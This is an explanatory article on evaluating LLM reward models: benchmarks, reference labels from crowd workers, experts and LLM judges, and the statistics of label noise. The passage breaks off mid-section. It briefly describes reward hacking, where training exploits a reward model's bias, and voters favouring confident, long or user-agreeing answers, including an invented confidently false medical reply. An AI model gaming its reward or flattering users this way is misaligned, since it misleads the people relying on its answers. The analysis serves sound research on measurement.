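# Crowd Workers, Domain Experts or LLM Judges as the Reference for Evaluating Reward Models

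## Reward models, their tests and the meaning of a reference label

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The LLM writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the human feedback to build the reward model, which then scores answers in place of people, who could never read every answer that a training run produces.

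Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the idea behind reward models to translation and summarisation systems of the 2010s, which researchers rewarded for sharing words with a text written by a person. Some of those systems produced clumsy text that scored well. RLHF, first tried on games and robots in 2017, replaced word overlap with a model of what people prefer, and by 2020 researchers were using it for summaries. Testing of reward models lagged behind their use, and Gehrmann notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, contains no evaluation of its reward model.

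Researchers test a reward model by comparing its choices with reference labels that mark one answer in each pair as better. Paid crowd workers, chat users, experts and other language models can all supply these labels, and the reward model's result depends on the source.

### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one of them labelled as better. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe for turning such pairs into a reward model: developers copy an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy on the labelled pairs. The link between the number and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the probability that people prefer A to B is

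$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. With scores of 4 and 1, the chance rises to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels more likely, which it does by reducing a quantity called the loss. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the labelled winner leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so the pairs that the model gets wrong affect the scores most.

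Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore treats the raw score as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measure of value. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) add in *HelpSteer2*, a paper on a preference dataset from Nvidia, that shifting all scores for a given prompt by the same amount changes no predictions. The scores can thus only rank answers to the same prompt. If a poem gets a 7 and an answer to a tax question gets a 3, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

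*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent training recipe for an open language model, took prompts from an older human-labelled dataset but used none of its labels in the RLHF stage. Instead, a publicly available reward model scored every answer the language model wrote, with a penalty for length, and no person judged any of them. If the reward model favoured a certain kind of bad answer, nothing else in that loop would have corrected it. When training exploits such a bias, scores rise but the answers get no better, or get worse, which is called reward hacking.

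Reward models are also used outside training. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers directly instead of using a learned reward model. General conversation has no such check, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out, and training there still depends on learned scores. This makes reward models difficult to test, because they matter most where it is hardest to say which answer is better.

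### Accuracy and the benchmarks

The standard test uses preference pairs that were not in the reward model's training data. The model scores both answers in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer labeled as better in the reference gets the higher score. A model that matches the reference on 870 of 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 87%, and random guessing would give about 50%.

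Before 2024, developers mostly ran this test on pairs held out from their own training data. Lambert and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy on such sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another so often. In response, they built RewardBench. *Evaluations*, the Interconnects newsletter post that launched it, called it the first benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four sections: ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. Many of the pairs were built so that the better answer is known in advance. In the coding part, for instance, the chosen answer is working code and the rejected one has a bug. Other labels depend on judgement, including some from GPT-4.

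By 2025 the best reward models already scored above 95% on RewardBench. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) called the benchmark "no longer relevant" for comparing them. They also found that the right answers in its mathematics pairs came in one format and the wrong answers in another, so a model could score well by recognising the layout. They switched to RM-Bench, which has similar categories but on which the best earlier model had reached only 70.1%.

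*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the direct successor to RewardBench, uses mostly unpublished prompts from real users and sets one right answer against three wrong ones. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Some of that drop comes from the format. A model that prefers the right answer in 90% of separate comparisons would rank it above all three wrong answers only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Accuracies from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

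No single benchmark has become the standard. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports results on five (RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE, RMB and JudgeBench). *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *RightDiff* (2026) still report the original RewardBench alongside its successors. Other benchmarks cover a single profession, such as the 1,331 Chinese legal pairs in *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

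### Scalar reward models and LLM judges

The model described so far, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, is a scalar reward model. Developers can also show a text-generating LLM the prompt and both answers and have it name the better one. This is a generative reward model, which Su and colleagues define as one that outputs written reasoning followed by a verdict. Some generative reward models are trained specifically for this task, while others are general-purpose LLMs given a suitable prompt, which are LLM judges in the ordinary sense. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that generative models do better on unfamiliar data and give reasons that a person can inspect.

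Benchmarks rank scalar reward models and prompted LLMs together. On RewardBench 2 at its release, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 77.2%, half a point ahead of the best scalar model. The gap was wider on the legal pairs, where Claude Opus 4.7, prompted and with no legal training, scored 86.9% and the best scalar model scored 78.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that general preference data transfer poorly to law and that good legal preference data are scarce.

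This matters for the choice of reference because LLM judges also produce reference labels. If the same LLM labels a benchmark's pairs and is then evaluated on them as a reward model, its own mistakes count as correct answers. This is the most direct form of circularity. With a scalar model, the circularity is less direct and comes through any training data that an LLM labelled.

### Who supplies the labels

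Reference labels come from three broad sources: ordinary people, domain experts and LLM judges. The ordinary people are either crowd workers, whom a company pays to compare answers without requiring expertise in the subject, or chat users, who vote without pay on answers to their own prompts. Domain experts are annotators chosen for a degree, a profession, work experience or a language.

Correctness labels are a fourth kind and do not depend on anyone's preference. They come from a unit test that runs the code or a script that compares the result with a known answer. Because they cover only questions with a checkable answer, they are limited as a reference for general conversation but useful as a control on the other three kinds.

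Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built PPE, the benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, from two of these kinds and kept them separate. One half holds 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. The other half holds answers that a program has marked right or wrong. The researchers left out expert annotators and LLM judges to avoid the biases of either. RewardBench 2 instead averages over references of quite different standing to produce its headline score. For factual questions, two LLMs had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. Small programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, and the benchmark's makers verified every mathematics item by hand.

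Only part of Nvidia's HelpSteer series is expert-labelled, though people sometimes cite all of it that way. HelpSteer2's annotators were general workers in the United States who lacked coding expertise, so Wang and colleagues filtered out programming prompts. HelpSteer3 used specialists only for its science, code and multilingual parts. The general part, 46% of the data, had no specialist requirement, and the multilingual part required fluency in the language but no test of subject knowledge.

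### Four meanings of "what people want"

A reference label can only be right or wrong relative to the preference that the developer wants the reward model to represent. Call that the intended preference. The phrase can mean at least four things:

- what users choose when they see the two answers;
- what they would choose if they were well informed about the subject;
- what the developer's guidelines ask for;
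- what is correct.

When all four lead to the same answer, as they often do, the choice of reference hardly matters. They differ in this invented medical case. Someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is fine for a sore back. The developer's guidelines bar the chatbot from advising individuals on combining medicines. There are four candidate answers.

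| Answer | Content | Wins if the intended preference is |
|---|---|---|
| A | Confident, with clear headings and bullet points. States that the two drugs do not interact, which is false. | what users choose |
| B | Plain prose. Explains that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. Places lisinopril's introduction in the wrong decade. | what well-informed users would choose |
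| C | Declines to advise and refers the person to a pharmacist. | what the guidelines ask for |
| D | One true sentence saying that the drugs interact, and no further help. | what is correct, on a strict check |

The person asking cannot see the error in A, since anyone who could would not have needed to ask. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of preference data, noting that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *DR-Arena* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, reports a real case of this. Human voters ranked one system above another, and an automated examiner reversed the order. Based on the logs, the voters seem to have favoured fluency and presentation, while the examiner penalised invented details. Reading selected logs is enough to establish that this happens, but not how often.

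If a reward model scores A above B, that same ranking counts as correct when the labels come from user votes and as wrong when they reflect an informed user's choice. An accuracy of, say, 80% therefore means little unless we know which of the four preferences the labels were meant to capture.

The label sources do not correspond one-to-one with the four meanings. Chat votes come closest to the first. Experts are the natural proxy for the second, though an expert who knows the pharmacology may also care about things that no patient does. Crowd workers resemble a sample of users but work under instructions, so their labels also partly reflect the developer's preference. HelpSteer3 annotators, for example, had to mark down answers in an unexpected language and check whether code had enough comments. An LLM judge can be prompted to target any of the four.

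Frick and colleagues combine two of the meanings by assuming that experts always prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. This seems safe for code that passes or fails its tests, but less so for answers B and D, where a sensible doctor might well forgive the wrong decade. Gehrmann's objection concerns the third meaning. Whether a chatbot should refuse a request depends on the application and on the policies of the organisation behind it, so Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks for reward models are of much use. The objection is strong for refusals and tone, where two companies can reasonably want opposite labels on the same pair, but weak for a bug in a program.

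### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Whichever preference is intended, one wants to know how consistently annotators apply it. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators, working independently, give the same label. It flatters them, because two people tossing coins would agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

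$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs and agree on 80. If each picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each instead picks the first answer 80% of the time, perhaps because they skim, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.38.

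When the order of the answers is random and ties are left out, the first answer should win about half the time, so kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one. *Diffusion Reward Models* cites raw agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, which gives a kappa near 0.26. Huang and colleagues report 84% raw agreement between their legal annotators without ties, based on a re-check of only 5% of the pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.68. Raw agreement fell to 79% when ties were counted.

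Some reports use a weighted kappa, which suits graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" because it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. HelpSteer3 reports a weighted kappa of 0.89. This figure is not comparable with the 63% because it uses a different formula and because Wang and colleagues had already discarded outlying annotations and the pairs with the widest disagreement.

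Such filtering may remove real differences of opinion. In MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, Wang and colleagues found that annotators favored different responses in 45.6% of the overall verdicts, whereas 87.1% of the examples had fully consistent labels on harmlessness. A single reference label per pair hides this difference in agreement.

High agreement also does not prove that the labels capture the intended preference. Two crowd workers who both wrongly prefer answer A because of its headings agree completely, and a third worker with the same background would probably not expose the mistake.

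## How mistakes in the reference change a reward model's score

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong, so any set of reference labels probably contains unnoticed mistakes. How these mistakes affect a reward model's score depends on how common they are and whether the reward model makes the same ones. We can calculate both effects with basic probability if one answer in each preference pair is better under the intended preference. This is a safe assumption when only one of two programs has a bug. It is doubtful for two poems, but still a useful starting point.

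### Independent errors

Let a be the probability that the reward model prefers the better answer, and q the probability that the reference label marks the better answer. A benchmark reveals neither number, only how often the reward model and the label agree. They agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because a pair has only one wrong answer to choose. If their mistakes are independent, the measured accuracy m is

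$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a$$

The second form is a straight line in a with slope 2q − 1. If the labels are right 75% of the time, the slope is 0.5. A reward model with a true accuracy of 0.90 then scores 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and one with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, so the true gap of ten points shrinks to five. A perfect reward model would score 75% and random guessing would still score 50%, so the range between them is only 25 points.

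The two models stay in the same order, as they do for any q above 0.5. But scores from benchmarks with labels of different quality are not comparable. The model that scores 0.70 here would score 0.82 against labels that are right 90% of the time. The number of answers also matters. RewardBench 2 has four answers per prompt, so when the model and the label are both wrong, they often pick different answers. If the wrong choices are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, labels that are right 75% of the time shrink a ten-point gap only to 6.7 points.

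Statisticians have long known such relations. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, reviews versions from 2003 and 2009 and compares the problem to grading a quiz with an unreliable answer key. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same straight line to test whether a language model's failure rate stays under a limit. It first converts the limit into the rate that an error-prone judge would report. In experiments, *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) found that better substitute labels gave better predictions of classifiers' true scores and ranks.

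Compression also makes similar reward models harder to tell apart. To distinguish two models on the same pairs as reliably as with perfect labels, a tester needs roughly 1/(2q − 1)² times as many pairs, or four times as many at q = 0.75. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived a similar ratio for measuring a single classifier's performance and described it as surprisingly low for realistic error rates. If each imperfect label costs a tenth as much as a perfect one, four times as many imperfect labels cost 40% as much in total.

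Collecting more pairs reduces only the sampling noise. Frick and colleagues used their 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes partly to "mitigate individual label noise", and a set of that size does bring the standard error of a measured accuracy below half a percentage point. But wrong votes still multiply the gap between two reward models by 2q − 1, where q is the share of votes that are right, however many pairs there are. If 75% of the votes were right, a ten-point gap would be measured as five points even with a million votes.

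### Errors that the reward model shares with the reference

Independence is often unrealistic. A reward model and the people or LLMs behind the labels may all favour longer answers, for instance, and then they go wrong on the same pairs. Let c be the covariance between the two being right, meaning the amount by which the probability that both are right exceeds aq. Since a and q themselves stay fixed, the probability that both are wrong must rise by the same c. Both events count as agreement, so

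$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q) + 2c$$

Errors that a reward model shares with the reference can reverse a ranking. In the following example, the reference is right on 85% of pairs. The better reward model has a true accuracy of 0.85, and its errors are independent of the reference's. The worse one has a true accuracy of 0.80 and shares errors with the reference, with c = 0.05.

| Share of pairs | Better model | Worse model |
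|---|---|---|
| Model and reference both right | 72.25% | 73% |
| Both wrong | 2.25% | 8% |
| Only the model right | 12.75% | 7% |
| Only the reference right | 12.75% | 12% |
| **Measured accuracy** | **74.5%** | **81%** |

Most of the worse model's lead comes from the 15% of pairs with a wrong label. The better model usually picks the better answer in these pairs and loses a point each time it does. The worse model's score of 0.81 is close to its true accuracy of 0.80, so the ranking is wrong because the better model's score is far below its true accuracy.

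In this example, the two sets of errors overlap moderately, with a correlation of about 0.35, but the worse model would overtake the better one with much less overlap. It does so once 2c exceeds the compressed gap, which is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. That requires c above 0.0175, or about 18 more joint mistakes per 1,000 pairs than chance would produce.

The distortion can be far larger in the worst case. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if we know only the fraction q of labels that are right, the measured score can be off by as much as 1 − q in either direction. At q = 0.85 that is 15 points each way, so only models more than 30 points apart are certain to be ranked correctly. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and guaranteeing their order would require labels that are right more than 99% of the time. The proof covers any imperfect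 source of labels, including crowd workers who stand in for experts.

The same paper proves that a ranking can turn completely upside down. The condition is that every model under test is right wherever the reference is right, and on some further pairs as well. A model then agrees with the reference on all the pairs that the reference gets right, plus the pairs that the model itself gets wrong, which gives

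$$m = q + (1-a)$$

If a reference is right 80% of the time and the models get right everything it gets right, models with true accuracies of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 receive measured accuracies of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so better models score lower. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that real classifiers come close to this condition, since a better classifier tends to get right most of what a worse one gets right. Old labels from a weak model could therefore be a particularly poor reference for a new generation of reward models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern in LLM judges, which overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

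Shared error can also be expressed as a difference in label quality. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, replaces the single q with two numbers: q₁, how often the judge is right when the model under test is right, and q₀, how often it is right when the model is wrong. The measured accuracy is then

$$m = a\,q_1 + (1-a)(1-q_0)$$

When q₁ = q₀, this is the formula for independent errors. For the worse model in the table, q₁ is 0.91 but q₀ is only 0.60, so the labels are less reliable where this model is wrong.

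Fiedler also reports a reversal in real data. On biology questions from a standard test, one language model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but two LLM judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at grading the better model's answers. They marked single answers right or wrong instead of labelling preference pairs, but the algebra is the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise found that uncorrected LLM verdicts ranked models differently from human votes on Chatbot Arena data.

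Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests against an imperfect third one. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found that the comparison was strongly biased when only one test's errors correlated with those of the reference. If c is the same for both tests, or both reward models, it raises the two scores equally and does not change their order. The comparison is therefore biased when one reward model is closer to the source of the labels than the other, for example because it was trained on verdicts from the same LLM that labelled the benchmark.

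c can be positive even when the reference and the reward model share no bias, because some pairs are hard for both. Suppose the reference is always right on the easy half of a benchmark and right 70% of the time on the hard half, and the same is true of a reward model that shares none of its biases. Each is right 85% of the time overall. Both are wrong on 4.5% of pairs, twice the 2.25% expected if their errors were independent, so c is 0.0225.

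The benchmark alone isn't enough to determine c either, so labels have to come from outside it. A score of 0.81 could belong to the worse model in the table or to a model with a true accuracy of 0.94 and independent errors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rankings built from an LLM's comparisons, where the data alone cannot separate answer quality from the judge's bias.

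### Estimating label quality from agreement

The quality of the labels, q, is easier to estimate, at least under favourable assumptions. Two annotators who are equally good and err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement p is

$$p = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2p-1}}{2}$$

An agreement of 73% implies that each annotator is right with a probability q of about 0.84. Merging labels raises accuracy further. The majority of three such annotators is right when at least two of them are, which has probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 93%.

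Kappa is roughly 2p − 1 on randomly ordered pairs, so the compression factor 2q − 1 is roughly the square root of kappa. A published kappa is therefore enough to estimate how much a benchmark shrinks true differences.

| Agreement | Kappa | q | A true 10-point gap measures | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 0.75 | 5.1 points | 85% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 6.8 points | 93% |
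| 84% | 0.68 | 0.91 | 8.2 points | 98% |

The first row matches the agreement reported for Anthropic's early preference data, and the last row matches that reported for LegalRewardBench's annotators. The LegalRewardBench figure comes from fewer than 70 pairs, so sampling error alone makes any q between about 0.85 and 0.96 plausible.

These estimates are probably too high in general, because annotators share errors with one another, as reward models do. If two annotators' errors covary by 0.05, the same 73% agreement implies a q of about 0.75, not 0.84. Hard pairs inflate the estimate even when annotators have no common bias. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard half, two annotators would agree on 79% of pairs, so the formula would give a q of 0.88 when the true value is 0.85. A majority of three would be right 89% of the time, not the 94% that independence predicts. Su cites experiments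 by Holodnak and colleagues in which methods that assumed independent annotators estimated accuracy less reliably as the annotators became more dependent.

The equation also has a second solution, because two annotators who are each right only 16% of the time would agree on 73% of pairs too. We can't tell from the agreement rate which solution is correct, though for most tasks the second is implausible. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that judges who are usually wrong are still useful if we know how often they are wrong. In Li's theorem, the bound on what an independent judge adds to a panel depends on (2p − 1)², where p is now the judge's chance of being right. A judge who is right 30% of the time is therefore as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, once the panel reverses the first judge's votes.

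*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a benchmark is meant to find the better of two classifiers and the budget for labels is fixed, one label each on more items works better than a majority vote of several labels each on fewer items.

The rule of 1/(2q − 1)² shows why. At q = 0.84, single labels require about 2.2 times as many pairs as perfect labels would. Majorities of three require only about 1.35 times as many pairs, but each pair needs three labels, so the total is about four times as many labels. The theorem is about picking a winner, and a developer who wants the score itself to be close to the true accuracy has more reason to pay for majorities. At least some pairs need a second label in any case, because q is estimated from agreement between labels. Neither plan helps with a mistake that most annotators make.

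### When annotators want different things

Two users can vote differently without either being wrong, for example when one wants a short answer and the other wants a detailed one. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which different groups of users systematically preferred different responses. The discussion so far has treated such disagreement as error.

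In a hypothetical set of pairs, one answer is brief and the other detailed. Sixty percent of users always prefer the brief answer, the other 40% always prefer the detailed one, and nobody votes by mistake. If each label is the vote of one randomly chosen user, a reward model that always favours the brief answer scores 60%, and one that always favours the detailed answer scores 40%. Two random users agree 52% of the time, so the formula gives q = 0.60, as if 40% of votes were mistakes.

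If each label comes from a majority vote instead of a single vote, the brief answer wins 65% of the labels with three voters per pair and about 98% with 101. With 101 voters, the first reward model's accuracy rises from 60% to about 98% and the second's falls from 40% to about 2%, although the users, the answers and the reward models are the same. Accuracy here depends on whose preference is chosen to count, so there is no true value for the labels to approach. A developer may decide that the intended preference is the majority's, in which case the minority's votes are errors by definition and the formulas apply again. That is a decision about the product, and no agreement figure can justify it.

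Accuracy also ignores how strongly a reward model favours its choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4. A reward model that puts the brief answer 3 points ahead, implying that 95% of users prefer it, gets the same accuracy as one that puts it 0.4 points ahead. Majority labels make this overconfidence harder to notice, and training on them can make it worse. The theory in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts that a model trained on majority votes becomes less well calibrated as more votes go into each label, so its probabilities move further from the real shares of people who prefer each answer. Keeping the individual votes avoids this. Frick and colleagues keep one user's vote per pair, partly to avoid fitting any single person's taste, and describe the set as an aggregate of many different preferences. On that view,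 some of what the formula counts as noise is information about the users.

Annotators disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because their preferences differ, and a single agreement figure does not separate the two. Showing the same annotators the same pairs again a week later would help. Someone who reverses a verdict was probably careless or indifferent, while a disagreement that persists suggests that the annotators have different preferences.

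Even stable, careful labels may measure the wrong thing. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of software that looks for infections around tooth roots, distinguishes whether a reference is independent and accurate from whether it captures the intended condition. Experts who mark dark areas on an X-ray provide a good reference for those areas but a weaker one for disease. Chat votes are likewise a weaker reference when the goal is to measure what well-informed users prefer.

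The agreement formula is still useful when there is no single correct answer. If each label comes from one annotator drawn at random, the q computed from agreement is an upper limit on the accuracy that any reward model can be expected to reach. On a pair where a share s of the population prefers the more popular answer, the best possible prediction matches the label with probability s. Two random people agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², because they can both prefer the popular answer or both prefer the other one. If s is the same on every pair, the best achievable accuracy equals q, and if s varies, it is lower. Where annotators agree 73% of the time, even the best possible reward model can be expected to score at most about 84%.

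## Labels from crowd workers and chat users

The labels that a dataset's makers choose to keep partly determine how much annotators agree, and therefore how well any reward model can score. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia hired about 1,000 people to judge answers under detailed instructions, then discarded much of their work. Chatbot Arena lets anyone vote on answers to their own prompts, without instructions. The PPE benchmark keeps one such vote per pair of answers, even if many other people would have voted the other way.

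### Paid annotation in HelpSteer2

More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations. Wang and colleagues removed the prompts that were not in English, sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them. They collected two answers to each prompt from different sources, mostly Nvidia's own models. The annotators worked through the data company Scale AI.

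At least three annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators scored the answer. Each answer had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth of the answers needed the extra two.

The annotators also compared the two answers directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. With seven options, annotators could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or declare that neither was valid. The researchers left out ties because they wanted annotators to look for small differences.

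The guidelines ranked following the prompt's instructions first, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Annotators were supposed to search the internet when unsure of a fact and to prefer answers that admitted uncertainty when a question had no definite answer. If two answers were otherwise equal, they were supposed to choose the shorter one.

### What filtering does to agreement

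The researchers coded each preference as a number from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), with no zero. For each pair they kept the three labels closest to one another and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped about 10% of tasks because even the three closest labels were more than two points apart, and 22% of samples because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. The first two rows below are their examples, and the other two are invented.

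| Labels | Three closest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Dropped, because the labels span four points |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Dropped, because the average rounds to 0 |
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Kept as 2 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | Kept as 1 |

In the third row, one annotator found the first answer much better, and the final dataset shows no trace of it.

The weighted kappa of the raw preferences was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the first filter and to 0.878 after the second. But the two filters together guarantee that the remaining labels agree on the winner. The scale has no zero, so two labels that favour different answers and are no more than two points apart must be −1 and 1. A mix of three such labels averages 1/3 or −1/3, so the second filter removes the pair. The final kappa is below 1 only because annotators differed on how much better the winner was.

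Keeping only the closest labels can create agreement where there is none. If five people each toss a coin to pick a winner, at least three will pick the same one, so the three closest labels always agree perfectly. The raw kappa shows that HelpSteer2's annotators agreed far more than they would have by chance, but some of the later rise in kappa is an artifact of this selection.

Other gains in agreement were probably real. Wang and colleagues raised kappa for the helpfulness scores from 0.465 to 0.706, partly by clarifying the guidelines for awkward cases. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and a final filter raised kappa to 0.791. By then, they and Scale AI had excluded about half of all annotations.

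Dropping contested pairs makes sense for training, where unclear labels may only add noise, but it limits what a test can measure. In the 352 pairs that the researchers set aside for validation, the retained annotators all chose the same winner. A reward model's accuracy on those pairs therefore doesn't measure how it performs on the roughly three in ten tasks that the filters removed.

### Open voting on Chatbot Arena

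A visitor to the site can vote for one of the two answers, press "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until one model does better. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, says its makers chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to set a consistent grading standard for so many people.

For PPE, Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these votes so that 20 popular, strong chatbots appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, then drew 16,038 pairs from what was left. None of these steps removes pairs because voters might disagree about them. Ties do not count towards a reward model's accuracy.

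PPE's votes come from 6,120 people, who cast 2.6 votes each on average. They cover more than 121 languages, but 8,842 of the pairs are in English, and Chinese and Russian have about 1,800 each. Excluding these three languages and German, Korean and Japanese leaves about 2,400 pairs for at least 115 languages, or about 20 per language. An accuracy measured on 20 pairs has a standard error of about 11 points, so PPE can test reward models in only a few of its languages.

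Reward models score low on these votes. The best scalar model that Frick and colleagues tested agreed with 66.6% of them, and a group of LLM judges voting together agreed with 68.6%. Each pair has only one vote, so we can't calculate how often two voters would agree, or how much reward models could still improve. If voters agreed on 63% of pairs, as the annotators of Anthropic's early data did, we would expect even the best possible reward model to match only about 75% of the votes.

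### Length, formatting and confidence

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) measured which traits voters reward. An LLM marked which answer in a pair showed more of a trait, such as verbosity, and the study compared the LLM's choices with the human votes. Its measure multiplies Cohen's kappa by the share of pairs in which both the LLM and the voter picked a winner. A value of 0 means no relation.

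On Arena data, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Concise answers scored −0.09 and answers that admitted limits or uncertainty −0.05. If there were no ties, a score of 0.17 would mean the more structured answer won 58% to 59% of the time. The effects are modest, but formatting and verbosity were more closely related to winning than correctness was, at least as an LLM judged correctness. Paid annotators without expertise can also favor verbosity, which scored 0.37 among them in the MultiPref dataset.

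French voters show a similar pattern. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. It estimated the effects of several features together, controlling for each chatbot's overall strength. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to 52.6%. Greater length raised the odds by 8% and more varied vocabulary by 17%.

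The preference for length was much stronger in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors to a conference and a website compared the chatbots' answers, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. That figure doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. One agent's chatbot typically answered in 61 tokens (words or pieces of words), about two or three sentences. After further training, its typical answer had 508 tokens and its rating rose sharply, even with a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, so some of the extra text was presumably useful.

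Long, well-formatted answers may win votes partly because they are better. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings help people read. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted a chatbot ranking to remove the effect of style, which moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places. If style won votes only because voters had poor taste, the adjustment should have brought the ranking closer to other measures of ability, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability better.

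The way annotators work also matters. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness score was only 0.08, while correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94. The same people gave both scores, so the second correlation may be high simply because annotators who liked an answer marked it high on everything. *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of role-play conversations, gave annotators detailed criteria and made them justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of comparisons, but the answers were short and left little room for padding, so the criteria may not fully explain this result.

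Arena has adjusted its leaderboard for length and formatting by default since May 2025. The adjustment applies to the chatbot scores estimated from many votes and doesn't change the individual votes, so a reward model tested on those votes still gains from favouring long answers. A tester could report accuracy separately for pairs of similar length, or compare the reward model with a rule that always picks the longer answer.

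### Agreement with the user

People may also vote for the answer that agrees with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this in three human preference datasets. An LLM rated how far each answer agreed with claims in the user's message. In a check on 299 examples, the LLM and the majority of human raters gave the same verdict 92% of the time on whether an answer had agreed inappropriately. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

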